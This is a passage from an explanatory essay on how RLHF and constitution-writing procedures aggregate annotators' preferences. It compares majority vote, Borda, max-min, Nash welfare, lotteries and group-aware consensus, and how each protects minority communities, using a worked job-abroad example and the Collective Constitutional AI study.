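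The result also depends on the earlier policy, because training multiplies the probability the model already gave each response by a factor that rises with the response's score. A response the model rarely wrote before will stay rare unless its score is very high. This puts Region C at a double disadvantage, because the model seldom writes y and most annotators vote against y when it does.

### Near-duplicate responses

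A response's Borda score depends on which other responses it is compared with. If annotators never see y, they compare only x and z, and x wins by 51 to 49. When y is included, z beats it easily and takes first place. Region C's answer, y, thus helps region B's answer, z, to win, even though y itself is far from winning.

The result also depends on how often each answer appears. Suppose the model generates 40 responses, of which one is y and the other 39 are near copies of x or z, and annotators treat copies of the same answer as equally good. Then x has the highest Borda score. In this example, z wins only if y makes up more than about 3% of the candidates. When a model generates its own candidates, y's share could easily be lower than that. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of responses from the same model usually contains no traditional answer.

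Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard reward-model training is sensitive to near-duplicates in its training data. To demonstrate this, they used the language model GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original descriptions gave the highest average score to the romantic ones. After the researchers added near copies of some descriptions, the highest average score went to those about art, although the simulated annotators' tastes had not changed.

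The proposed remedy weights each response by how different it is from the others. It treats every possible response as a point in a space where similar responses are close together. A candidate's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate, so two near copies split roughly one share between them. With these weights, adding copies made little difference to the scores in the Paris experiment.

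Procaccia and colleagues note that they designed the experiment to show the problem, and that it does not measure how common such duplicates are. The remedy also depends on how the developer measures similarity. "Talk to your parents first" and "get your parents' agreement first" use nearly the same words, so a general-purpose measure might treat them as copies, even though the difference may be what matters most to people in region C.

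### When everyone agrees and the model still gets it wrong

If a reward model could give every response its own score, it would always respect a unanimous preference. A response that everyone prefers to another does at least as well against every other rival too, so it has a higher Borda score. But a real reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it calculates scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for every response.

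Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that this can reverse a preference that every annotator shares. Their proof uses a simple reward model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The example below uses their numbers with invented meanings. Three responses about the job abroad differ in how much they encourage independence and how clearly they are written:

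| Response | Independence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 2 | 1 |
| Consider it | 1 | 1 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

Sixty of 100 annotators value independence and clarity equally, so they rank the responses in the order shown. The other 40 dislike responses that encourage independence and don't care about clarity, so they rank them in reverse. The annotators therefore split 60 to 40 on every pair. "Consider it" beats "Stay" by the same margin as "Go" beats "Consider it", although only the first pair differs in clarity. Since the extra clarity seems to win no additional votes, training gives clarity a weight of zero and independence a weight of about 0.27.

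Now someone rewrites "Stay" so that it is a little clearer (0.2) and encourages independence a little less (−0.1). The 60 prefer the new version because the gain in clarity outweighs the loss of independence, and the 40 prefer it because it encourages independence less. All 100 prefer the new version, but the reward model scores it lower than the old one because the model has learned to reward only independence.

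Ge and colleagues show that adding a comparison between the two versions to the training data may not correct this. They add a near copy of each of the three responses, which produces 15 pairs. The two groups of annotators disagree about 14 pairs and agree about one. If the copies are close enough to the originals, training still reverses the unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues explain that the model has to fit all the comparisons with the same few parameters. Two almost identical responses have almost the same score whatever the weights are, so getting their order wrong adds very little to the loss.

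Majority labels don't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that produces a reward model of this simple kind and uses only the winner of each majority vote can also violate unanimity. They designed a rule that avoids this by excluding every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference, then following the Copeland ranking as closely as the model allows. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another method that produced fewer violations than standard training on both synthetic and real preference data, though it doesn't eliminate them.

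A more complex reward model does not necessarily prevent this failure. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that it can still occur when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or the output of a small neural network of any fixed width, within certain limits on the network's parameters. Better data can help the simple model. They show that its training respects unanimity in an idealized setting where the differences between compared responses are equally large and point equally often in every direction of the feature space. Even then, training can reverse the majority's ranking.

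These are all constructed examples, and nobody has shown how often the failure occurs in commercial models. Developers usually train the features along with the weights, which gives the reward model much more freedom than the simple version. Unanimity is also rare among 100 annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore think the result matters more for constitutions, where each of a few principles acts like a voter. Under such a constitution, a response could be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward. The theorem implies that minorities can also lose on points where they agree with the majority.

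### What studies of real annotators show

In 2021, before chatbots were popular, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and Mark Díaz studied datasets in which several people had labeled each text. According to Chua and colleagues' summary, they found that majority voting can under-represent some social groups and pass that bias on to models trained on the labels. When a dataset includes only the majority label, its users can't tell whose opinions were left out, so the three argued that researchers should release each annotator's labels.

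Ali and colleagues give more direct evidence about language models by comparing models trained on ratings from different groups. They separately varied the raters and the treatment of disagreement, and both affected the trained models. The treatment of disagreement seems to have mattered more for toxicity, although the researchers reported the two effects on different scales. A developer who recruits a diverse group of raters and then takes a majority vote may still lose much of the benefit of that diversity.

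Chua and colleagues looked more closely at what a single winner leaves out. They took topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, and used a language model to write prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. That model and two others each answered every prompt. One was supposed to agree, one to disagree and one to take a balanced position, though the models didn't always follow these instructions. The final data came from 20 participants, including Malay, Chinese and Indian Malaysians and members of several indigenous groups from East Malaysia. The researchers randomly assigned three participants to each of 107 prompts.

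In most preference datasets, annotators have to choose between responses, so one wins even if they would have been happy with either. Chua and colleagues instead let participants accept as many of the three responses as they liked. Participants accepted more than one in 70% of cases and all three in 26%. As a result, 79% of the prompts had more than one response with majority support.

The written reasons show that a procedure that keeps only one winner can discard responses that are neither wrong nor unpopular. On a prompt about an employee who wanted to express solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a response with pragmatic career advice. Two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against the employee's obligations, which the procedure would have discarded. On another prompt, about a village proverb, the winner gave practical advice, and the discarded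 response explained that the proverb was a gentle invitation, not an insult.

The study's best-known example, the date of independence, is an illustration, not a result. If most annotators choose 1957, a reward model learns to score 1963 lower, although both dates are defensible. A response that gave both dates and explained the difference would avoid the problem, much as z does in the example of the job abroad. But annotators can prefer that response only if the model generates it and they are shown it alongside the others.

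Some of these results are weaker evidence than they seem. The first response in each set won on 57 prompts, the second on 36 and the third on 14, although the three had majority support about equally often, on 79, 80 and 73 prompts. Chua and colleagues take this as evidence that choosing winners distorts the pattern of support, but 44 of the prompts had no unique winner, so how they broke ties may explain much of the first response's lead. On 23 prompts, or 21%, all three participants accepted at least two of the same responses. Random acceptance at the overall rate of 65% would produce this on about 18% of prompts, so this stricter test doesn't clearly separate shared judgment from generous rating either.

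Three raters per prompt are also too few to reveal a minority judgment. If 30% of Malaysians would accept a response, at least two of three random raters will accept it about 22% of the time, making a minority view look like the majority's. If a community makes up 15% of the pool, it will supply at least two of the three raters on only about 6% of prompts. Since the researchers assigned raters at random, three people from the peninsula could have judged a question about Sabah. The researchers therefore think 79% is probably an underestimate, but random assignment could also have made responses look more widely accepted than they are.

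The study measures how often training on a single winner discards answers that most of their raters accepted. The 79% therefore excludes answers like y, which one community strongly prefers and most other people reject. To find such answers, a developer would need enough raters from each community to measure its judgment separately, and would have to keep each community's ratings apart at least until the reward model is trained.

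## Which aggregation rules protect minorities better than majority vote?

A developer who has kept each region's ratings separate can combine them by a rule that protects minorities better than majority vote. Most such rules depend on how strongly people prefer one response to another, so suppose each of the original 100 annotators also rates the three responses to the job question from 0 to 10. Everyone gives their favorite 10 and their last choice 0. Region A's 51 people still rank the responses x, z, y, region B's 30 rank them z, y, x, and region C's 19 rank them y, z, x.

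Which response has the highest average rating depends on how people rate their second choice. If they consider it a decent compromise and give it 6, the noncommittal response z averages 7.2, against 5.1 for x and 3.7 for y. If they consider it barely better than the worst and give it 2, z falls to 4.4 and x comes first with 5.1. A developer who maximized average satisfaction would then choose x, even though 49 people rate it 0.

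### Helping the worst-off group

An egalitarian developer would look at the least satisfied group instead of the average. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a separate reward model for each group of annotators and then look for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{g} R_g(\pi)$$

where $R_g(\pi)$ is the average reward that group $g$'s reward model gives the policy, and the usual penalty for drifting from the earlier model still applies. During training, the algorithm repeatedly finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the policy in that group's favor.

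If second choices are worth 6 points, this rule always gives z, so every region gets at least 6. If they are worth 2, no single response is tolerable to everyone, so the rule gives x, y and z equally often, and each region averages 4 points.

This guarantee doesn't depend on a group's size, so region C would have the same claim with one member as with 19. That helps small communities, but it also helps small groups with extreme demands. Three people who rate every response but one at 0 could influence the policy as much as all of region A.

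The result also depends on how the developer draws the groups. Suppose second choices are worth 2 points and the developer treats regions B and C as one group of 49. The best policy for the worse-off of the two groups then chooses x 33% of the time, z 67% of the time and never y. Region C's average falls from 4 points to 1.3, although nobody's ratings have changed.

Chakraborty and colleagues use an algorithm to find the groups. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits each reward model to its assigned annotators, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. With simulated annotators from two groups of equal size, it sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. Real regions overlap far more than these simulated groups, and the developer still has to set the number of groups in advance.

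The researchers also measured how well an ordinary reward model predicts a minority's preferences, using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different tastes. With equal numbers from each group, the model predicted the second group's picks 70% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, the figure fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

By the minority's standards, a language model trained on that lopsided reward model beat the untrained one only 45% of the time, while the max-min version beat it 60% of the time. Two other pairs of simulated groups gave similar results. The majority did no worse under max-min than under lopsided training. However, each figure is based on only about 50 prompts, and some of the groups' tastes were easier to reconcile than those of Regions A and C, which want opposite advice. In a smaller experiment, for example, the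 majority wanted cheerful film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can be both.

Max-min also needs a good reward model for the group that supplies the least data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that as the minority's share of the data shrinks, max-min training produces worse responses for that group, because the method estimates the minority's reward poorly. The paper's remedy is to use everyone's data to learn the features that the groups share. That should work for qualities such as clarity, but it can't teach the model the judgments on which a community differs from the others.

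Comparing groups is also difficult because a group's comparisons determine only the differences between its scores. A developer could add 5 to all of region C's scores without changing any prediction, but region C would then look better off than it is, and the algorithm would stop helping it. The groups' scores therefore need a shared zero point, and choosing one is a value judgment that the comparisons can't settle.

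### Nash welfare

Nash welfare multiplies people's satisfaction scores instead of adding them. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but multiplying the values for one person from each half gives 4 for the first response and 3 for the second, so Nash welfare favors the first, which treats people alike. Group-aware consensus similarly scores a statement by multiplying the agreement rates of different opinion groups.

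In the job example, z wins if second choices are worth 6. Neither x nor y can win as a fixed answer, because each gets a 0 from somebody, which makes the whole product 0. If second choices are worth 2, the best policy mixes the responses, giving x 42% of the time, y 13% and z 45%. Unlike max-min, this rule accounts for each region's population.

It also guarantees every united group something in proportion to its size. Suppose $n$ people rate the responses and $u_i$ is person $i$'s average satisfaction under the policy that maximizes the product. Maximizing a product is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms. At the maximum, giving any response $y'$ slightly more often can't raise that sum, which means that

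$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u_i(y')}{u_i} \le n$$

where $u_i(y')$ is person $i$'s rating of $y'$. If $k$ people have identical ratings and give $y'$ a 10, their terms alone add up to $10k/u$, where $u$ is their shared average. So $u$ must be at least $10k/n$. Region C, with 19 of the 100 people, is sure of at least 1.9 points out of 10, and in the second case it gets 2.2. The proof doesn't need the developer to know who belongs to region C, only what each person's ratings are.

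The main objection is that people can misstate those ratings. Nobody gains by using bigger numbers throughout, because doubling all of one person's ratings doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the zero point matters a great deal, since someone who claims that a response would leave them with nothing can veto it as a fixed answer. A developer has no easy way to check whether the claim is sincere.

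### Following a randomly drawn annotator

The random draw mentioned earlier is a simpler way to give minorities a proportional share. In each conversation, the model follows one randomly chosen annotator. Any group of annotators with the same favorite gets a share equal to its size, so the model gives x 51% of the time, z 30% and y 19%, regardless of the annotators' second choices. Nobody can gain by exaggerating, and the developer needs only each person's first choice.

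However, the lottery represents region C in the totals without doing much for any particular person who lives there, because the person who gets an answer is usually not the person whose judgment produced it. If users are distributed like the annotators, a user in region C gets y in 19% of conversations. Across all three regions, only 39% of users get their favorite response, compared with 51% if the model always gives x.

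The lottery also ignores compromises. If second choices are worth 6 points, region C averages 3.7 points under the lottery and 6 when the model always gives z. Region B loses more, averaging 4.1 points instead of 10. Only region A prefers the lottery, and in this example both minorities do better under Borda, which picks z.

Small groups with dangerous views have the same guarantee as everyone else. If one annotator in 200 wants the model to encourage violence, the model will do so in one of every 200 relevant conversations. To prevent this, a developer would have to exclude some responses before the draw, and people will disagree about which ones.

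### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Other rules randomize without giving each group a share. To define a maximal lottery, let $M(i,j)$ be the share of people who prefer response $i$ to response $j$, minus the share who prefer $j$ to $i$. If one lottery draws a response with probabilities $p$ and a rival lottery draws one with probabilities $q$, the first wins on average by

$$\sum_{i,j} p_i\, q_j\, M(i,j)$$

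A maximal lottery is a choice of $p$ for which this number is never negative, whatever the rival. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model toward the same target. The model plays against versions of itself, each trying to write the response that a random annotator would prefer, until neither side can improve. (The method shares only John Nash's name with Nash welfare.)

In the job example, x is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery picks x every time. Its lead is only 2 percentage points, but any lottery that sometimes picked y or z would lose on average to always picking x. Under this rule, a united group with more than half of the people gets its favorite in every conversation, and a smaller group is guaranteed nothing. As with majority labels, if two people switched from region A's ranking to region B's, all the weight would move from x to z.

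The rule mixes responses only when majorities conflict. With equal regions and the cycle described earlier, where x beats z, z beats y and y beats x, it gives each response one third of the time. Randomizing is a sensible way to treat a cycle, but it doesn't by itself protect a minority.

In practice, developers add a penalty for moving away from the earlier policy, which softens the result for some minorities. Suppose the earlier policy gave all three responses equally often and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. The trained model then gives x about half the time, z nearly as often and y about 2% of the time. This helps Region B, whose favorite almost ties with x, but not Region C, because most people prefer z to y by a wide margin.

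If second choices are worth only 2 points, the four approaches compare as follows:

| Rule | x | z | y | Region C's average points | Everyone's average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote or maximal lottery | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5.1 |
| Random annotator | 51% | 30% | 19% | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Nash welfare | 42% | 45% | 13% | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Max-min by region | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.0 | 4.0 |

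Protecting region C lowers the population's average by 0.6 to 1.1 points. The loss falls on region A, whose average drops from 10 points to between 4 and 5.7.

### A good average can hide a neglected minority

The best argument for Nash learning is about average satisfaction. Comparisons don't show how strongly people feel, so a developer may choose a response that does much less good than another. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss by a training method's distortion, which is the best average satisfaction any policy could achieve divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and 3 means the method may achieve only a third of what was possible.

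They assume that satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model. Someone who values one response $d$ more than another picks it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\eta d})$, where $\eta$ measures how reliably picks follow values. At $\eta = 5$, a person who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99% of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning is

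$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

This is about 2.5 at $\eta = 5$, so the method guarantees at least 39% of the best possible average. The paper also proves that no method can guarantee more if each person makes only one comparison.

For example, suppose 9% of people value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 91% value that response at 0 and the others at 0.04. At $\eta = 5$, the minority nearly always picks its favorite, while the majority picks against it only slightly more often than not because it hardly cares. These effects cancel, so every response wins half its comparisons. The minority's favorite has an average value 2.5 times as high as any other response, but the comparison data don't distinguish it from the others. With many responses to choose from, a developer could find it only by luck.

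Ordinary preference training does worse than Nash learning. If nothing keeps the policy close to the earlier model, its distortion is at most the square of the Nash learning bound, which is 6.4 at $\eta = 5$, and for large $\eta$ it is at least about twice the Nash learning bound. With a limit on how far the policy can move, distortion can grow exponentially with $\eta$. In the example that proves this, most comparisons involve a response that the model hardly ever gives. These comparisons distort the relative scores of the two responses it does give, and the trained model ends up giving the one a tiny minority prefers, so a bad aggregation rule can also neglect the majority.

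But low distortion guarantees only that average satisfaction is high, however unevenly it is distributed. When second choices are worth 2 points, always giving x achieves the highest possible average, so the ratio for that population is a perfect 1 even though regions B and C get nothing.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the bound of Gölz and colleagues to every group that the developer names in advance, even if the groups overlap. The method gives different lotteries to users in different groups. Overlap makes this difficult because a young woman in region C, for example, belongs to several groups but can receive only one lottery. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite and the model is free to give it to them, the group's distortion approaches 1.

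Brodkey and colleagues tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Coffee is a much easier subject than family duty, and the method works only if the model has data on which groups a user belongs to. The error also depends on how many people from each group take part. If a community makes up 1.5% of a proportional sample, the whole sample would have to be about 67 times as large for the community's results to be as accurate as those for the full population.

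### Why one comparison per person is not enough

Max-min and Nash welfare depend on how satisfaction is spread among people, which total votes may not reveal. For example, suppose two populations choose between x and y. In the first, nobody cares and everyone picks at random. In the second, half the people strongly want x and half strongly want y. If the developer asks each person once, both populations split about 50 to 50. An egalitarian developer would look hard for a compromise in the second population but would have no reason to in the first.

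Asking each person twice would distinguish the two populations. A person's two answers would match only half the time in the first population but nearly always in the second. The developer has to record that both answers came from the same person.

Halpern and colleagues report that two teams have proved that one comparison per person can't show which of two responses a more egalitarian rule should prefer. Both teams assume that the value a person places on a response is a weighted sum of its features. Chidambaram and colleagues also assume that people's picks follow the Bradley-Terry model, while Ge and colleagues assume that people always pick the response they value more. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what share of the population holds each set of weights. The developer can then optimize Nash welfare or any other measure.

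These results describe what could be learned from the data in principle. They require very large samples and features that capture what people care about. If the features describe how much a response encourages independence but not whether it respects parents, no number of comparisons will recover region C's judgment. The second comparison also doesn't settle whether one person's 10 means as much as another's. The practical advice is still easy to follow, because annotators usually judge many prompts and developers need only keep each person's answers linked. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, whom the same survey cites, show that asking people to pick the best of three responses can also supply the missing information under suitable conditions.

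### Giving each group a place on the list

Some decisions can have several winners, such as which principles go into a constitution or which views a balanced answer mentions. Suppose a developer wants six principles and lets the 100 annotators approve or reject a long list of proposals. Region A's 51 members all approve the same six, and the people in regions B and C each approve different ones. If the developer takes the six proposals with the most votes, region A's choices fill the list.

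Justified representation rules this out. When $n$ people choose $k$ items and a group of at least $n/k$ people all approve the same item, at least one member of that group must approve one of the chosen items. With six principles the threshold is 100/6, or about 17 people, so each of the three regions is large enough to qualify. With five principles the threshold is 20, and region C falls one person short. A community that makes up 1.5% of the participants would need a list of 67 principles to be large enough.

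Justified representation is a weak condition, because a list satisfies it for a group if just one member approves one item on the list. It also doesn't stop a developer from giving a small group far too much space. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) describes nine people who hold one opinion and a tenth who holds the opposite. A summary with one statement for each side satisfies justified representation but makes the split look even.

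Their paper builds on *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a stricter version. In that version, the developer must be able to match people to the $k$ items in blocs of equal size, so that an opinion held by more people gets more of the list. The matching must leave no group of $n/k$ people who all value one item at or above some level but are each matched to an item they value below that level.

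People usually vote only on statements that somebody has already proposed. Fish and colleagues also use a language model to write new ones. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Participants describe their views in their own words and rate a few sample statements.
2. The language model looks for a bloc of $n/k$ people and writes a statement that its least satisfied member will rate as highly as possible.
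3. The model predicts how each remaining participant would rate the statement, and the procedure matches the $n/k$ people with the highest predictions to it.
4. The procedure sets those people aside and repeats the process with the others until the list is full.

If the model wrote the best possible statements and predicted every rating correctly, the result would always meet the stricter condition. In the job question, if second choices are worth 6 points and x, y and z are the only statements, the procedure would fill a list of ten with five copies of x, four of z and one of y. Region C has enough people for one full bloc. Its other nine members share the last bloc with one person left over from region A, so they get the compromise.

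Fish and colleagues tried the procedure on abortion policy. They used GPT-4o to condense the views of 100 US residents into five statements. A second sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched each statement to 20 of them. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally," the top two of seven levels. Only one person felt less than "well" represented.

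This is an impressive result on a divisive subject, but the threshold was 20 people, so the procedure gave no guarantee to a view held by 10% of Americans. The guarantee also depends on how accurately the model predicts people's ratings. GPT-4o's predictions were off by a little less than one level on average, and when two people had rated the same statement differently, it correctly identified the one who liked it more 83% of the time. Those figures come from American opinions on a much-discussed topic. A model that knows less about region C would probably predict its members' ratings less accurately, which would weaken the guarantee for the people it is supposed to protect.

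Boehmer and colleagues designed their version of the procedure to tolerate such errors. They prove that inaccurate predictions weaken the guarantee gradually, so a group may need to be somewhat larger than its fair share to be guaranteed a place. Their version also limits the total number of words instead of the number of statements, which lets a large group have either one long statement or several short ones. It did better than four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality when tested on four sets of opinions from drug reviews and an online deliberation about improving a city.

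Even with a representative list of principles, somebody still has to decide what the model should do when they conflict, as when a constitution contains five versions of "respect the user's choice" and one of "honor the family's wishes." A developer who draws principles at random during training would get something like the random-annotator rule, with its advantages and problems. A representative list works best where the model can present several views side by side.

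### Reward models that disagree as people do

A developer can also preserve disagreement during training by using several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of weighted reward models calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that prefer one response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. In the job example, the developer could use three reward models, one with each region's ranking, and weight them 51%, 30% and 19%. The developer could then fine-tune a separate policy on each reward model and show users all three answers, let users choose a policy, or sample a policy according to the weights. Sampling would give each region's answer the same probability as following a random annotator.

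The method needs no information about who made each pick or which groups exist. This protects annotators' privacy and avoids arguments over how to draw the groups. But it also means that the developer can't be sure of recovering the real groups, as a different set of rankings for the same example makes clear:

| Weight | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | x | z | y |
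| 19% | x | y | z |
| 49% | z | y | x |

These reward models are also perfectly calibrated. By weight, 51% rank x above z, 51% rank x above y and 81% rank z above y, matching the annotators. Yet none of them ranks y first. A developer who ended up with this set and sampled from it would give x 51% of the time, z 49% of the time and never y, which is region C's answer. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't show what share of people would rank each response first. They suggest collecting rankings or asking people to choose the best of several responses. Without such data, calibration doesn't guarantee that a group of 19% will ever see its preferred answer.

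Finding a perfectly calibrated set is intractable in general, but a small set can be approximately calibrated. The researchers prove that the number of reward models needed grows only in inverse proportion to the allowed error, measured as the average squared gap between the reward models' weights and the annotators' shares. They build the set by training one reward model on the observed shares, then training each new one on the remaining error, adjusting the weights each time.

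They tested this on four datasets in which several raters had judged each comparison. In three, the raters were people, about 4 to 8 per comparison, and in the fourth they were other models. Two to four reward models were usually enough to match the observed shares better than any single reward model that always sides with one response, and the improvement faded after about six. The reward models in each set also ranked new responses differently from each other. But the researchers didn't know which groups the raters belonged to, so the tests can't show whether any minority was better represented. As in the example by Wu and Bodhwani, a set of models could match the overall shares and still misrepresent the groups behind them.

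To avoid extreme reward models, Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove outliers while losing only some calibration. An outlier in their theorem must disagree with the population at least twice as often as the best possible reward model. In the job example, a reward model with region C's ranking would disagree with a random annotator about a random pair 61% of the time, compared with 39% for region A's, so it wouldn't count as an outlier. But on subjects where most people agree, the best reward model might disagree with them only 10% of the time, and one that disagreed 25% of the time could be removed. A community with an unusual but reasonable judgment is therefore most at risk on subjects where everyone else agrees. Before removing outliers, a developer should check which options they rank highest.

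### Who chooses the rule

The same ratings can support x, z or a mixture, so choosing a rule is itself a value judgment, and a language model may end up making it. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave three recent models the ratings of two users who had to agree on one of five options. In 1,200 of the cases, the option with the highest total rating differed from the one best for the less satisfied user. When the prompt didn't say who should decide how to balance the two users, the models recommended a single option 93% to 98% of the time.

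When the users said they wanted to make that choice themselves, the models almost never committed to an option. Instead, they explained which option each rule would favor and asked the users which rule they wanted. All three models could also apply either rule without error when told to, including the one that protects the less satisfied user. Without instructions, however, they usually chose a rule themselves, and different models chose differently. A developer who wants a model to protect minorities in group decisions should therefore specify the rule or train the model to ask.

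## What happened when a sample of Americans wrote a model's constitution?

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public input into AI, asked about a thousand Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. They selected rules using group-aware consensus, a score designed to protect minorities from the majority, and trained a model on the selected rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes each step in enough detail to check how well the score protects minorities.

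### Who took part

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. The company's tools didn't cover race, so the sample may have included too few people from some racial minorities, and the researchers couldn't check.

Huang and colleagues also wanted people who knew something about generative AI, so participants had to report that they had talked about it with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, many people were confused or submitted spam. The filter probably excluded more than half of American adults, because only 58% had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, and many people who have heard of a product never read about it or discuss it. The researchers had assumed from the 58% figure that the filter wouldn't skew the sample much.

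### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Participants voted on Polis, an open-source platform that shows people one short statement at a time and lets them agree, disagree or pass. The researchers supplied 21 seed statements as examples, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things." After 30 votes, participants could add statements for others to vote on. They wrote 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34, which doesn't fit its totals.)

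Moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant, duplicate or impossible to train into a model, which left 275. Some of these decisions required judgment. Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI*, which shares the paper's title, gives the example of a removed proposal to keep AI from people with criminal records.

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by their votes alone. It gives each person a position on a two-dimensional map, so that people who vote alike end up close together, and then looks for clusters. In this case it found two. The group-aware consensus of a statement $s$ is the product of its agreement rates in all the groups $G$:

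$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Here $P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$ is the estimated chance that a random member of group $g$ agrees with statement $s$. Polis adds 1 to the group's agree votes and 2 to its total votes, then divides the first number by the second, so a group that hasn't voted yet counts as evenly split. The total includes passes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement. The Computational Democracy Project, the organization behind Polis, writes in *Group Informed Consensus* that even one small group united against a statement should be able to keep its score low.

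The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution that Anthropic was already using, then took the public's statements from the highest score down until they also had 95 ideas. This put the cut-off at 0.723. Matching the number of ideas made the two constitutions comparable and reduced the risk that training would fail, but it also meant that the length of Anthropic's document determined how much agreement a principle needed. With two groups, a statement equally popular in both needs about 85% agreement in each. If one group is unanimous, at least 72% of the other must still agree.

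Finally, the researchers merged statements that repeated an idea and reworded them as instructions, which produced 75 principles. Because training draws principles at random, duplicates would have given repeated ideas extra weight. Anthropic acknowledged that keeping duplicates would have "better preserved majority opinions," and the team wasn't sure it had made the right choice. Merging probably helped minorities by making the weight of less common ideas more equal to that of popular ones, but only for ideas that had already passed the cut-off.

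### Vetoes without protections

Suppose the 100 people in the job-abroad example vote on two statements, and Polis identifies the three regions as its opinion groups. The numbers are invented.

| Statement | Region A (51 people) | Region B (30) | Region C (19) | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI should tell adults to decide for themselves, whatever their family thinks." | 90% | 90% | 30% | 79% | 0.24 |
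| "The AI should support families that make decisions together." | 40% | 40% | 95% | 50% | 0.15 |

Both group-aware consensus scores are far below 0.723, so the developer drops both statements. Region C has blocked a rule that 79% of people wanted to impose on it, which is the purpose of the score. But regions A and B have just as easily blocked the rule that would have protected region C, because the score lets a group block a rule it opposes but doesn't secure protections that other groups reject.

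Dropping both statements isn't neutral, because a model with no principle on the subject relies on the rest of its training. Zhang and colleagues found that models already lean toward secular answers that stress individual autonomy. Region A can accept those answers more easily than region C.

The score gives a small group's support some extra weight. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) work through a case with groups of 70 and 30 people and a statement that 60 people support. If 60% of each group supports the statement, it scores 0.36. If its supporters are everyone in the small group and 30 of the 70 people in the large group, it scores 0.43. At the experiment's cut-off, a statement that everyone in the small group supports would need 81% support overall, compared with 92% for one that everyone in the large group supports. But no statement can pass unless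 nearly three quarters of the large group agree with it.

Remesh, a similar platform, scores a statement by its lowest agreement rate in any group. The statement that protects region C (0.40) would therefore rank above the one that imposes on it (0.30), though a developer who required broad agreement would still reject both.

Neither platform's score accounts for the size of the objecting group. A cluster with 3% of the participants could block as many statements as a cluster with half. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) develops a more graduated approach, in which a group needs to be large to block an option.

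### Who counts as a group

Region C can use its veto only if the software recognizes it as a group. Suppose a third statement has 70% agreement in every region. Its rank relative to the statement that region C rejects depends on how the developer draws the groups:

| Opinion groups | Score with 90%, 90% and 30% agreement | Score with 70% everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 0.79 | 0.70 |
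| A with C, B alone | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| B with C, A alone | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| A, B and C separately | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The statement that region C rejects ranks higher until region C becomes its own group, even though nobody has changed their vote. Scores also fall as the number of groups rises. A statement with 86% agreement in every group scores 0.74 with two groups, 0.64 with three and 0.47 with five. A developer who fixed the cut-off in advance would therefore approve fewer principles only because the software had found more groups. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the number of ideas instead.

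Polis picks the number of groups with a statistical measure of how cleanly the clusters separate. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges in *Opinion Groups* that there is no one "right way" to find these groups. Gelauff, who studied 119 Polis conversations for *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), notes that the software can report only two to five groups. He also found that no one can reproduce the reported groups from the votes alone, because the software builds each clustering on the previous one. He advises organizers to run their own analysis once voting has closed. Huang and colleagues published their votes and calculations, so other researchers can test different groupings.

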